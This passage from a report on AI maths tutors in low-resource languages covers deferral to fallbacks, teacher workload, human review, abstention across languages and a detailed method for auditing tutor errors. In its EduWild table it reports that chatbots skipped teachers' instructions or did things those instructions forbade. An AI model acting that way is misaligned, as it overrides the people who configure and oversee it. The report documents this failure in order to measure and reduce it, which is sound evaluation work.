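| Stronger model | Hard questions | The phone is offline, or the model is also weak in the language |
| Classmate | Slips and misread questions | The classmate has the same misconception, or the pupil studies alone |
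| Teacher | Misconceptions and local terms | Many pupils call at once, or school is over |
| Remote human tutor | Long explanations | The phone is offline, or few tutors speak the language |

When a tutor uses a calculator, the model writes the sum and a program computes it. This removes arithmetic errors but not errors of understanding. If the tutor reads *saa mbili* as 2 am, the program will correctly add three hours to the wrong time. The tutor should therefore show the pupil the sum before giving the result.

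Stored material can cover much of a course. Eedi, the maths platform in the UK trial of LearnLM, has more than 60,000 multiple-choice questions, and its staff have matched each wrong option to a common misconception. When a pupil picks a wrong option, the platform can show a human-written hint for that mistake. According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, pupils corrected their mistake 65.4 per cent of the time after a stored hint and 93.0 per cent after a conversation with LearnLM under human supervision. They got the first question of the next topic right 56.2 per cent of the time after a hint and 66.2 per cent after a conversation. A full worked solution might do better than a hint, but the trial did not test one.

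For a factual question, the software can show a textbook passage unchanged so the model can't reword it badly, though the software can still pick the wrong passage. An answer in English may help a pupil who will sit the exam in English, or whose partner can read it aloud, but it is useless to a pupil who reads only Hausa.

A tutor that runs on a cheap model can send doubtful questions to a leading one. If it passes on 10 per cent of questions to a model that costs ten times as much, the total bill roughly doubles. The extra spending may not help much in some languages, since even Gemini 3.0 Pro got more than a fifth of the original Twi maths problems wrong. A tutor on WhatsApp loses every online fallback when the connection drops, including a calculator that runs on the company's server. Schools with unreliable internet need some fallbacks on the phone or on paper, such as a printed sheet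 of worked solutions.

A classmate costs no money and is already there. Where pupils share a screen, the tutor could ask the partner to solve the problem separately before the two compare answers, so that neither is as likely to pick up a wrong method from the other.

### How many questions a teacher can take

Suppose 25 pairs of pupils each get 20 replies from the tutor in a 45-minute lesson, and the tutor passes 10 per cent of them to the teacher. The teacher would have 25 × 20 × 0.1 = 50 replies to handle, an average of one every 54 seconds. At two minutes each, they would take 100 minutes.

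The Sierra Leone trial suggests that 20 replies may be too many for such a lesson. Conversations there averaged about 15 messages, perhaps half of them from Gemini. Each pair seems to have had roughly one conversation per lesson, judging by the hours of use that Google reports. The 24 classes with Gemini had 871 pupils, or about 18 pairs per class. At eight replies per pair, deferring 10 per cent would produce about 14 calls, which would still take the teacher nearly half an hour.

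These calls would add to those teachers already get. The Sierra Leonean teacher who described pupils calling from every side said they called because they had trouble reading. A message telling a weak reader to ask the teacher may lead to a second call if the pupil can't read it.

A teacher who can spare 20 minutes has time for about ten calls. In the class of 25 pairs, fallbacks that don't need the teacher would first have to settle 40 of the 50 deferred questions. The hypothetical Hausa tutor with its 90 per cent cut-off would be much harder to manage, because it would defer about 167 of the 500 replies and those fallbacks would have to settle 94 per cent of them.

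Software can reduce the interruptions by giving the pair another task and saving the question for later. If six pairs are stuck on the same problem, the teacher can explain it once at the board. A class discussion at the end of the lesson would be a good time for this, though it works best when all pairs are given the same problems. The software should send the teacher a checked solution if it has one, because some teachers are unsure of the subject.

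### Human review of every message

In the UK trial of LearnLM, which ran in five secondary schools in May and June 2025, seventeen qualified teachers reviewed all 3,617 drafts before pupils saw them. They sent 74.4 per cent unchanged and edited or rewrote the rest. The most common reason for a change was pacing (44.3 per cent), often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had found the answer. Another 19.5 per cent of changes concerned tone.

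The later review found the five factual errors mentioned earlier (0.1 per cent of drafts). In one, LearnLM put the Chinese word for "triangle" into an English sentence. In another, it gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3.

The teachers therefore read more than 700 drafts for each factual error found. This is an inefficient way to catch factual errors when the model works in English, on school maths, with the correct answers supplied. In a language where the tutor gets one answer in seven wrong, the same reading would catch many more errors, but far fewer people would be available to do it.

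After the trial, the LearnLM researchers ran a small simulation in which some tutors played pupils. A tutor working alone could manage an average of 2.3 conversations at once, compared with 3.5 for a tutor reviewing LearnLM's drafts. At that rate, a class of 25 pairs would need about seven reviewers. For a lesson in Hausa, they would all have to read the language well, be able to teach maths and be free at the same time, and a school system that had such people could put them in classrooms instead.

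Tutoring by LearnLM with a human reviewer is also not much cheaper than tutoring by a human alone. The researchers estimated that it cost £0.86 per conversation, compared with £1.00 for the human tutor. LearnLM accounted for less than half a penny of the £0.86, and the rest was the reviewer's pay.

Human tutors are scarce, but each could cover more pairs by reviewing only the doubtful drafts. If 10 per cent of drafts needed review and the work fell in proportion, one person could cover about 35 pairs. This estimate is optimistic, because the reviewer would have to read the earlier conversation each time. Wrong answers would also reach pupils unreviewed if the AI tutor was confident in them.

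#### Reviewers with less training

A ministry might instead recruit trainee teachers or educated speakers of the language, but they may trust the AI too much. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people received advice from a language model while judging whether tutors had praised pupils appropriately. The advice made novices more accurate overall, but they followed it too often when it was wrong. Experienced tutors, by contrast, often overrode correct advice.

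AI can help weaker tutors teach better, according to J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*. It describes a trial in which 783 tutors taught maths online to 1,013 pupils, and about half of the tutors could ask a program called Tutor CoPilot for suggestions. Among pupils with lower-rated tutors, 65 per cent passed the test at the end of a session if their tutor had the program, compared with 56 per cent if not. Across all tutors, the figures were 66 and 62 per cent. The program cost about $20 per tutor a year. But the trial took place in the United States, and these results do not measure how often tutors rejected wrong suggestions.

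Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* points out that Tutor CoPilot offered three suggestions, while LearnLM drafted one. Choosing among three might make a reviewer read more carefully than approving one, although neither trial tested this. A ministry can check its own reviewers by slipping wrong drafts into a practice session and counting how many the reviewers approve.

A larger trial may show whether supervised AI tutoring improves standardised test scores, the main outcome registered in Brazão's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026). The trial involves 1,525 pupils in ten UK schools over 12 weeks, according to Eedi's *Launched*. Eedi planned to share the results in summer 2026, but none seem to be public yet. A person again reviews every AI message, so this trial will not test an unsupervised tutor either.

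### Can models tell when to hold back in other languages?

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, measured how often models answered when they were right and abstained, or declined to answer, when they were wrong. Abstention methods developed for English did up to 20.5 per cent worse in low-resource languages. One method asked the model how confident it was. Aya-13B, a multilingual model, gave meaningful numbers in well-resourced languages but repeated the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question in the others. In those languages, a tutor built on it would never answer if the confidence cut-off were 0.88 and would almost never abstain if it were 0.75.

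Feng and colleagues had the model propose an answer, write three short reviews of it in languages related to that of the question, and then decide whether the answer was true. On knowledge questions in seven South Asian languages, GPT-4 decided correctly 67.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent for the best earlier method. In well-resourced languages, it decided correctly 78.5 per cent of the time.

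When Aya-13B wrote the reviews of GPT-4's answers, the figure for the South Asian languages rose to 71.5 per cent. A weaker model that handles the language better may therefore be a useful check on a stronger one.

Developers cannot safely decide in English when a tutor should hold back an answer and then apply that decision to other languages. When the model held back on a question in one of three related languages, it also did so in at least one of the other two 74.5 per cent of the time. For three unrelated languages, the figure was 48.1 per cent.

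The reviews can also be wrong. In *CausalAbstain*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025) had the model decide several times with and without each review, and ignored reviews that had little effect on the decision. This raised GPT-4o's share of right choices from 60.5 to 66.0 per cent in Telugu, but only from 72.5 to 73.8 per cent across all eight languages. With three rounds in each of three languages, the method needs nine reviews per question, which is a lot for a cheap tutor.

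GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old, so current models may be better at choosing when to hold back an answer. But a test of newer open models still found differences between languages. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, translated 313 maths problems, and 1,102 versions altered to have no solution, into French and Greek. Most models rarely flagged an impossible problem until their instructions allowed them to call it unsolvable. With that permission, Gemma 4 31B and two Qwen3 models caught impossible problems about equally often in English, French and Greek, but they rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English.

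A version of Llama with extra training in Greek withheld answers more often in Greek, both when it should have and when it shouldn't have. Recognising that a problem is impossible is different from recognising that the model lacks the information to solve one. Still, a developer should explicitly allow the tutor to withhold answers, then count how many correct answers it withholds in each language.

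### Does deferral serve some learners less?

A tutor that defers most in low-resource languages gives the least help to pupils who may have few other sources of it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) calls deferring to people "far from a neutral fix", because a system tends to be least certain about groups that are rare in its data. If the developer of the invented tutor knew only its average accuracy in each language, the expected harm per answer would be about 0.4 in English (0.05 × 8.5) and about 1.2 in Hausa (0.14 × 8.5). With a deferral penalty of 1, the tutor would answer every English question and defer every Hausa one.

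How much Hausa-speaking pupils lose depends on the fallbacks. With the 90 per cent cut-off, the tutor gives 184 right answers and passes on 100 questions. If the fallbacks answer 80 of those correctly, pupils get 264 right answers, slightly more than the 258 from a tutor that never defers, and they see 16 wrong answers instead of 42. If the fallbacks answer only 20 correctly, pupils get 204 right answers. To match the tutor that never defers, the fallbacks must answer at least 74 correctly. The objection therefore holds for a tutor with no fallbacks.

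Lowering the cut-off in Hausa until the tutor answers as many questions as in English would give more wrong answers to pupils who may be less able to notice them. Holding both languages to the same error limit would instead give pupils fewer answers in Hausa. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this effect for groups with higher error rates and advises developers to monitor how many answers each group gets as well as the errors. Until the model improves in Hausa, no cut-off can equalise both errors and the number of answers.

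The same error limit seems the better choice, provided the developer also pays for fallbacks. Pupils and ministries can see that an answer is missing and complain about it, but most wrong answers go unnoticed.

The rule also permits riskier answers where pupils lose more when the tutor defers, and they lose most where nobody can take over. This can be reasonable for a pupil studying alone the night before an exam, who may be better off with a doubtful answer and a way to check it than with nothing. But a company could use the same argument to avoid building any fallbacks. A buyer should ask how much the company assumed pupils lose when the tutor defers, and what it would take to reduce that loss.

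Some of the unfairness comes from using one cut-off for every language, which can be fixed with little labelled data. Yao and colleagues describe an experiment with a text classifier in African languages that gave a set of possible labels for each text. The researchers chose one cut-off so that the set would contain the right label 90 per cent of the time. It did on average, but in Somali it did so only 77.5 per cent of the time. Setting a separate cut-off for each language solved the problem, using 100 to 200 labelled examples.

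Teachers can also use the deferred questions to see where new stored solutions would help most. If 30 of the 100 deferred Hausa questions are about fractions, a teacher can write and check solutions for those first, and the tutor can use them the next time a pupil asks.

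## How to audit a running tutor for the errors it teaches

Even with warnings and deferral, some wrong answers reach pupils, and the way to count them is to audit real conversations. An audit has seven steps:

1. Log conversations with consent, and remove names.
2. Draw a random sample of the tutor's messages, and a separate sample of risky ones.
3. Have two teachers who speak the language rate each message.
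4. Estimate the error rate.
5. Test whether pupils learned the errors.
6. Correct the errors, both in the tutor and with the pupils who saw them.
7. Repeat the audit after every change of model.

Testing whether pupils learned the errors is the hardest step, because auditors need to know which pupil was using which device.

### What published audits have counted

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EduWild*, collected 1,726 conversations with 217 chatbots that college teachers had set up on Playlab, a non-profit platform. Many of these were teachers trying out their own chatbots, so the researchers counted failures only in the 900 conversations that students and other intended users had with 35 of them. They sorted the failures into 29 types. These were the six most common:

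| Failure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Skipped a step in the teacher's instructions | 53.8% |
| Did not explain at the start what it could help with | 33.4% |
| Gave too much information at once | 27.1% |
| Asked several questions at once, most of which went unanswered | 21.1% |
| Did something the teacher's instructions forbade | 16.6% |
| Gave false information or marked an answer wrongly | 10.1% |

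The chatbots broke their teachers' instructions far more often than they gave wrong content. Breaking an instruction is not always a tutor error, as when the chatbot leaves out an introduction, but it can lead to one, for example if the chatbot marks an answer without first asking for the pupil's working as the teacher told it to. The 10.1 per cent may also leave out some tutor errors, because the researchers coded missing a pupil's mistake and rejecting a right answer separately.

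An error rate per conversation looks much higher than one per message. The 900 conversations averaged about 12 messages, of which the chatbot probably wrote six. If errors were spread evenly, errors in 10.1 per cent of conversations would correspond to errors in roughly 2 per cent of the chatbot's messages. Auditors should state which rate they are reporting.

All the users were adults, and more than half of the conversations were with five chatbots, so these rates may not apply to children using a maths tutor in Hausa. The list of failures is still a useful starting point for an audit.

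Guides to evaluating AI services in poor countries are easier to find than error rates for those services. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), a brief on a guide published with The Agency Fund and IDinsight, divides evaluation into four levels: whether the AI performs as intended, whether people use the product, whether it changes what they think and do, and whether it improves outcomes such as learning. For the first level, the brief recommends at least 30 to 50 test questions with ideal answers, and expert review of the AI's replies. This is a sensible minimum before launch, but a tutor that answers all 50 correctly could still have an error rate of almost 6 per cent.

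The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* describes FarmerChat, which advises about 1.6 million farmers in six countries. Its developers' plan for improving it includes having experts rate real chat logs and using those ratings as feedback. On one set of test questions about crops, further training raised the share of correct information the model retrieved from 26% to above 50%. The article, co-written by the head of the organisation that runs FarmerChat, gives no error rate for farmers' real conversations.

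Other organisations have started by measuring whether people take up a chatbot and find it usable, as in the small pilots behind *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts*. The World Bank's *The future is Africa* calls for quality checks throughout the life of an educational AI product, an aim the Gates Foundation and Fab AI share. An audit of the errors a tutor teaches would be one such check.

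### Logging conversations

For each message, the log should record the time, language, grade, topic and model version, along with the instructions and stored solution that the model received. Without the stored solution, raters cannot tell whether the model made a mistake itself or copied it from that solution.

In the Sierra Leone trial, Google obtained consent from parents and teachers and agreement from pupils, and the field monitors handed out and collected the forms. If many families don't return the form, the audit covers only part of the school, so auditors should check whether the missing pupils are in different grades or have lower marks than the pupils who are included.

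Google removed personal details automatically, but software can do this badly. A presentation at Glocal Evaluation Week (2026) describes evaluators who tried many prompts to get ChatGPT to find personal details in transcripts. ChatGPT was inconsistent and sometimes marked whole paragraphs, so they went back to finding the details by hand. Local nicknames and village names may be even harder for software to recognise. Someone who speaks the language should therefore check the sampled conversations for personal details before the raters see them.

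A voice tutor's transcripts also need checking against the recordings, because raters who see only a misheard question will think the tutor answered what the student asked. Jacobs and colleagues corrected every transcript this way in their study of a Scratch tutor. They transcribed the recordings on their own computers, so they did not have to send children's voices to another company.

The school should replace each pupil's name with a random code instead of deleting it, and keep the list that matches codes to names. The auditors see only the codes. They can then compare a pupil's conversations with the same pupil's results on a later test without knowing who the pupil is.

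### Drawing the sample

Auditors should draw messages at random from the whole log, separately for each language. Suppose that a tutor sent 40,000 messages in English and 10,000 in Hausa during a term. The auditors draw 600 from each and find 12 errors in English (2 per cent) and 36 in Hausa (6 per cent). Simply pooling the samples would give an error rate of 4 per cent, which is too high because Hausa makes up half of the sample but only a fifth of the log. The tutor's overall rate is:

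0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%

Within each language, the sample should cover every grade and topic in proportion to use. This keeps the sample from missing a topic by chance, but it doesn't give a reliable error rate for each one. With three grades and five topics, a sample of 600 messages has about 40 per combination, and finding no errors in 40 messages is compatible with a true error rate of 7 per cent.

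A second, targeted sample helps to find serious errors. It could include messages in which:

- the tutor praised an answer that differs from the stored solution
- the tutor changed its answer after a pupil objected
- the pupil mixed two languages
- the tutor's confidence was only just high enough for it to answer
- a pupil or teacher reported a problem.

Auditors must leave this sample out when they calculate the tutor's error rate. If 20 of 100 risky messages are wrong, the tutor's overall rate is probably much lower than 20 per cent. A targeted sample can also miss common errors. The review of LearnLM's drafts may have done so, because it covered only the drafts that human tutors had changed.

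### Having teachers rate the messages

Two teachers who speak the language should independently rate each message, without knowing which model version wrote it. They also need to see the surrounding conversation. Jacobs and colleagues always read the preceding turn, and when that was not enough, they read further back or watched the screen recording.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), a paper on training AI tutors, lists several errors that raters could look for. The tutor may say something mathematically false, reject a right step, confirm a wrong one, or leave a pupil's mistake uncorrected. Raters can judge whether a mistake was left uncorrected only at the end of the conversation, because a tutor that asks a question after a mistake may be about to address it.

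Knowing where an error came from also helps the developer. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* distinguishes between errors in which the tutor invents something about the pupil's work, invents something about the task, or gives incorrect feedback or an incorrect solution of its own.

Raters should then record how serious each error is. A simple scale might be:

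| Severity | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Confusing, but unlikely to lead to a wrong answer | The tutor uses an unfamiliar word for "numerator" |
| Moderate | Leads to a wrong answer to this question | The tutor says that 6 × 7 = 48 |
| Serious | Teaches a rule that gives wrong answers to other questions | The tutor praises 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 |

The measured error rate can double if raters count imprecise or misleading turns as errors. In the German study, 17 per cent of turns contained a central factual error, and another 19.1 per cent were imprecise or misleading. In one of the latter, the tutor told a pupil that the cat must go straight four times to walk in a square, without mentioning that it has to turn. Counting both groups would raise the error rate to 36 per cent.

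The two sets of ratings also help estimate how many errors both teachers missed. Suppose one teacher finds 10 errors in 600 messages and the other finds 9, and 7 of these are the same, so together they have found 12. The second teacher caught 7 of the first teacher's 10, or 70 per cent. If the second teacher caught that share of all errors, there were 9 / 0.7, or about 13, so both teachers missed about one. The true number is probably higher, because both teachers are likely to miss the same subtle errors.

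Two teachers who each rate the same 600 messages, at two minutes per message, need 40 hours in total, plus time to settle disagreements. This work has to be repeated for every language. In *How AI evaluation works in practice*, Fuletra and You (2026) interviewed organisations that use AI in fields such as health and law. These organisations found expert review slow, costly and hard to expand, but considered it unavoidable.

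### Estimating the error rate

The English sample had 12 errors in 600 messages, or 2 per cent. With so few errors, the usual "plus or minus" interval is inaccurate, so auditors should use the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of messages with errors (0.02), *n* is the number of messages (600), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval is about 1.1 to 3.5 per cent.

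If the teachers had found no errors in the 600 messages, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.5 per cent. At that rate, a random sample of 600 would contain no errors about 5 per cent of the time (0.995⁶⁰⁰). Dividing 3 by the number of messages is a quick way to get this upper limit. In a log of 40,000 English messages, a 0.5 per cent rate would mean 200 errors.

#### Why messages from one conversation count for less

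These calculations assume that messages are independent. Messages from the same conversation usually aren't, because a tutor that misreads the question at the start may give five wrong replies for the same reason. The auditor learns little more from reading all five than from reading one.

In the German study, the share of fully correct turns ranged from 46 to 94 per cent across sessions, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. With about 51 turns per session, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of only about 7 points, so the errors clustered in certain sessions.

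Auditors can divide the number of messages by the same 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* used earlier for pupils in one school, where *m* is now the number of sampled messages per conversation and *ρ* their similarity. The German figures imply a *ρ* of roughly 0.07. With that value, three samples of 600 messages with a 2 per cent error rate would give:

| Sample | Counts as | 95% interval | Upper limit if no errors found |
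|---|---|---|---|
| 1 message from each of 600 conversations | 600 messages | 1.1–3.5% | 0.5% |
| 8 messages from each of 75 conversations | about 400 | 1.0–3.9% | 0.7% |
| 50 messages from each of 12 conversations | about 135 | 0.6–6.0% | 2.2% |

Sampling one message per conversation gives the most precise rate, but the teachers have to read far more text to understand each message. Rating a few messages from each conversation is a reasonable compromise. Auditors should calculate *ρ* from their own ratings, since it may be higher for another tutor.

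### Correcting an AI judge's count

Teachers cannot read 50,000 messages in a term, but an AI judge can. It will miss some errors and flag some sound messages, so its count needs correcting. The correction depends on the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of errors it catches, and its specificity, which is the share of sound messages it clears. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that statisticians have long used for imperfect medical tests:

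true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that a judge flags 6 per cent of messages, catches 70 per cent of errors and clears 97 per cent of sound messages. The true rate is then:

(0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.67 ≈ 4.5%

Out of 1,000 messages, about 45 would contain errors, and the judge would catch 31 of them. It would also flag 29 of the 955 correct messages, so almost half of its 60 flags would be false. A teacher should therefore confirm each flag before anyone corrects a pupil.

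#### Measuring the judge in each language

A judge that works well in English may miss more errors in Hausa, flag more sound messages, or both. In these invented cases, it flags 6 per cent of messages each time:

| Judge | Errors caught | Sound messages cleared | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 70% | 97% | 4.5% |
| In Hausa, if it misses more errors | 40% | 97% | 8.1% |
| In Hausa, if it also flags more sound messages | 40% | 95% | 2.9% |

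An auditor who used the English figures for Hausa would report 4.5 per cent in every case. Auditors also can't easily predict whether a judge will be too lenient or too strict. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* cites a study of nine languages in which GPT-4 tended to give high scores, especially in languages with fewer resources. But Belay and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 mostly scored tutoring replies in African languages lower than native speakers did, with larger differences in languages such as Yoruba and Zulu. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that developers need to check both the judge and how they prompt it in each language.

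To measure sensitivity and specificity, auditors compare the judge's verdicts with the teachers' ratings of the same messages. They need a separate result for each kind of error that matters. Liu and colleagues used a GPT-5.6 judge that agreed well with people on 45 conversations (kappa 0.85), but that figure combined all 29 types of failure. If wrong content was as common in those conversations as in the full set, only four or five of them contained any. The high kappa is therefore weak evidence that the judge detects wrong content.

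#### When the correction is too uncertain

When errors are rare, a small mistake in estimating the judge's specificity has a large effect on the corrected error rate. Suppose the 97 per cent figure comes from 300 sound messages. The true specificity could then be from about 95 to 99 per cent, which would put the corrected error rate between about 1.7 and 7.1 per cent. By comparison, two teachers who rated 600 messages themselves got an interval of 1.1 to 3.5 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1.

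A low count, or even zero, isn't reassuring either if the judge misses most errors, because the true error rate could still be high. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, found that the judge it tested caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault.

Auditors can get more out of the judge by using it to adjust the teachers' estimate, a method that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes. Suppose that the teachers find errors in 4 per cent of a random sample. The judge flags 5.5 per cent of that sample and 6 per cent of the whole log, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too few errors. The auditors add part of the difference to the teachers' figure:

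4% + 0.5 × (6% − 5.5%) = 4.25%

The factor of 0.5 depends on how well the judge's flags match the teachers' ratings. With the sensitivity and specificity in the English example, 600 teacher ratings combined with the judge's flags would be about as informative as 900 teacher ratings alone. This is a useful gain, but teachers still have to do the rating.

The interval also has to allow for errors that cluster in conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem in reviews of scientific papers by drawing whole papers at random from the data, varying the judge's sensitivity and specificity within their uncertainty, and recalculating the result. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. Auditors of a tutor can do the same, drawing whole conversations instead of papers.

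### Testing whether pupils learned the errors

To find taught errors, auditors turn serious errors from the log into test questions. If the tutor accepted 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, the question should use different numbers, so that it tests the rule and not the pupil's memory. Each wrong option should come from a different mistake:

| Option for 1/4 + 1/5 | How a pupil might get it |
|---|---|
| 9/20 | Correct method |
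| 2/9 | Adding the tops and the bottoms, the error that the tutor accepted |
| 1/9 | Adding only the bottoms |
| 1/20 | Multiplying the fractions |

Pupils who learned the tutor's error should choose 2/9 more often than similar pupils who never saw it. Auditors should set two or three questions for each error and ask pupils to show their working on at least one, because a pupil can also pick 2/9 by guessing.

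The random sample will contain too few examples of any one error for this comparison, so the auditors have to search the whole log. For the fractions error, a simple program can find every pupil who added fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators. A teacher then checks how the tutor replied.

#### Choosing the comparison group

The right comparison for pupils whose wrong answer the tutor accepted is with pupils who made the same mistake but whose tutor pointed it out. An auditor who compared them with all other pupils would blame the tutor for misconceptions they may already have had. When the tutor introduced a false fact itself, the right comparison is with pupils who asked the same question and got a correct answer.

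A language model can reply differently to the same message, so two pupils in the same grade may send nearly identical messages and only one may get a wrong reply. Which pupil gets it is partly chance. Auditors should also match pupils on earlier test scores and school.

Suppose they find 120 pupils whose mistake the tutor accepted and 120 similar pupils whose mistake it corrected. On a test two weeks later, 42 of the first group (35 per cent) and 24 of the second (20 per cent) choose 2/9.

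difference = 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15

standard error = √(0.35 × 0.65 / 120 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 120) ≈ 0.057

95% interval = 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.057, or about 4 to 26 percentage points

The tutor's wrong replies seem to have left about 18 of the 120 pupils with a mistake that a correct reply would have removed. Allowing for pupils who share a school would widen the interval. In the earlier formula for taught errors, this 15 per cent replaces (1 − *d*) × (1 − *c*) × *r*, so auditors don't need to measure separately how many pupils noticed the error, how many were corrected by someone else, and how many would repeat it.

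#### Linking shared devices to pupils

Auditors cannot do any of this unless they know which pupils saw which message. Google could not link its Sierra Leone transcripts to test scores, and the Playlab users were anonymous. Google also noticed that pupils sometimes continued an old chat on a later day, so a single chat can mix several lessons.

A class register would solve most of this. At the start of each lesson, the two pupils at a device enter their codes and open a new chat, or the teacher writes the codes beside the device number on a sheet. The record should also show who typed, since the pupil taking notes may have paid less attention to the reply. On a family phone, the tutor can ask which child is using it. Some codes will be wrong, so someone should check the codes from a few lessons against the attendance list.

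#### Biases that remain

Matching cannot remove every difference between the two groups. Weaker pupils may write less clear messages, which cause more tutor errors, and they would do worse on the test even without those errors. To check for this, auditors can add questions on a topic where neither group saw an error. If the group that saw the fractions error also does worse on those questions, the groups probably differed from the start.

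Other problems make the tutor look better than it is. A pupil in the comparison group may have picked up the error from a friend. Teachers who rate the log may miss an error, which puts some pupils who saw it in the comparison group. Pupils who left school or missed the test may be the ones the tutor confused most. A randomised trial could avoid some of these biases, but only by deliberately giving some pupils wrong answers, which no school should allow.

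### Correcting the tutor and the pupils

The developer should first fix the cause, for example by adding a checked solution or changing the tutor's instructions, and then rerun the saved conversations to see whether the error is gone. The developer should also search the log for other cases. In the earlier example, teachers found 48 errors in the two samples, but at rates of 2 and 6 per cent, the whole log would contain about 1,400.

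Teachers should hear about a serious error before pupils do, because some teachers also learn from the tutor. They need to know what wrong rule the tutor taught, the correct method and the codes of the pupils who saw the error. Since pupils share screens and copy from each other, a short lesson for the whole class will often work better than messages to individual pupils. The teacher can present the error as a common mistake, without naming anyone, and have pupils explain why it is wrong.

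Pupils who study alone need a message from the tutor the next time they open it, or on WhatsApp if they have stopped using it. For the fractions error, it could read:

> I made a mistake last week when I said that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 was right. 2/5 is less than 1/2, so it can't be the sum. What do you get if you change both fractions to sixths and add them again?

The message gives pupils a reason to reject the old answer and a task to do, while a general notice that "some answers last week were incorrect" would give them neither. Pupils about to take an exam should get their correction first. A printed note sent through the teacher or family may be the only way to reach pupils who have changed phones or left the school.

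Auditors shouldn't leave a known error in place for weeks to measure it. They can give the test at the start of the correction lesson. To find out whether the lesson works, a school system could teach it to a random half of the affected classes on Monday, test all of them on Thursday, and teach it to the other half on Friday.

### Repeating the audit after a change

An audit applies to the version of the tutor that wrote the sampled messages. Providers can change the model without the school asking, as happened during the Sierra Leone trial. The model in Jacobs and colleagues' study also changed between their test in November 2025 and the lessons in December, because the service offered only the latest version. This may be one reason the tutor missed more mistakes in class than in the test.

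Before a planned update, the developer should test the new version on every error that earlier audits found. The auditors can also take several hundred saved conversations, cut each off at a random point, and have the old and new versions each write the next reply. Teachers then rate both replies without knowing which version wrote which. The comparison is precise because both versions reply to the same pupils and questions. It cannot show how the rest of a conversation would have gone, so the auditors still need a new random sample of conversations after the update.

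Comparing two versions of a tutor using separate random samples takes many messages. If the error rate doubled from 2 to 4 per cent, auditors who sampled 600 messages from each version would detect the change only about half the time. To detect it four times out of five, they would need about 1,100 messages from each.

Changes to the tutor's instructions need an audit too. Liu and colleagues wrote additional instructions to address the six most common failures and tested them with 200 college students, half of whom used the original chatbots. Wrong content fell from 10.3 to 2.1 per cent of conversations, but the share in which the chatbot gave away the answer too early rose from 6.0 to 9.8 per cent. An audit of only the six targeted failures would have missed this increase.

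When the tutor model changes, the auditors also have to check again how well the AI judge catches errors, because it may be worse at catching the new model's errors. They have to do the same when the judge itself changes. The Center for Global Development's playbook recommends recording which version each user had, so that evaluators don't mix results from different versions.

IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* suggests measuring a product's impact once, testing later changes with smaller experiments, and repeating the full evaluation when enough has changed. The test for taught errors could use a similar schedule. The message audit is cheaper and should follow every model change.

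### Who should audit, and what to publish

Auditors need to be independent of the company, and their pay should not depend on the result. The ministry or funder should choose and pay them, because a company that pays for its own audit can decide not to rehire auditors whose findings it dislikes. A teacher-training college, a university or an examinations board could provide raters who know the curriculum and the language.

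The company still has to supply the log and explain how the tutor works, but the auditors should draw the sample of messages themselves. To do this, they need a list of all message ID numbers, including those from failed or abandoned conversations. They can compare the total with the provider's bills or the schools' usage records to check that nothing is missing.

J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises funders to match their demands to a product's stage of development and not to ask for impact evaluations too early. Even a small pilot can have teachers rate a few hundred messages. The test for taught errors can wait until enough pupils use the tutor.

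A published audit should include:

- the model version, dates, languages and grades
- the number of messages in the log and how the auditors drew the sample
- the error rate and its interval for each language, by severity
- how often the raters agreed
- the AI judge's sensitivity and specificity in each language, if the auditors used one
- the results of any test for taught errors
- what the developer corrected, and how many of the affected pupils received a correction.

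It should also describe the serious errors in enough detail for other developers to test for them, but leave out pupils' messages. In a small school, a topic and a date may be enough to identify a child. Liu and colleagues plan to publish their codebook and analysis code, and to share conversations only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone. They also warn against using the failure labels to grade learners or rank teachers. A school that expects its log to count against its staff or pupils may stop reporting errors.

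## How to decide whether to launch, restrict or withdraw a tutor

Whether the error rate found in an audit is acceptable depends on what help pupils would get without the tutor. A tutor that gets one answer in twenty wrong may be far better than no help but much worse than a good teacher. Most ministries are choosing among imperfect options, some of which are supported by better evidence than AI tutors are.

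### What pupils get from their teachers

*The Quality of Health and Education Systems Across Africa* (Gatti, Andrews and colleagues, 2021) analyses World Bank surveys of 3,297 schools in nine African countries, carried out between 2012 and 2016. On unannounced visits to public schools, 22 per cent of teachers were absent, and another 16 per cent were at school but not in their classroom.

The surveyors also tested teachers on fourth-grade material, partly by having them mark pupils' work, such as the incorrect answer 86 − 58 = 38. On average, teachers correctly answered about four in ten of the language and maths questions and two in ten of the questions about teaching methods.

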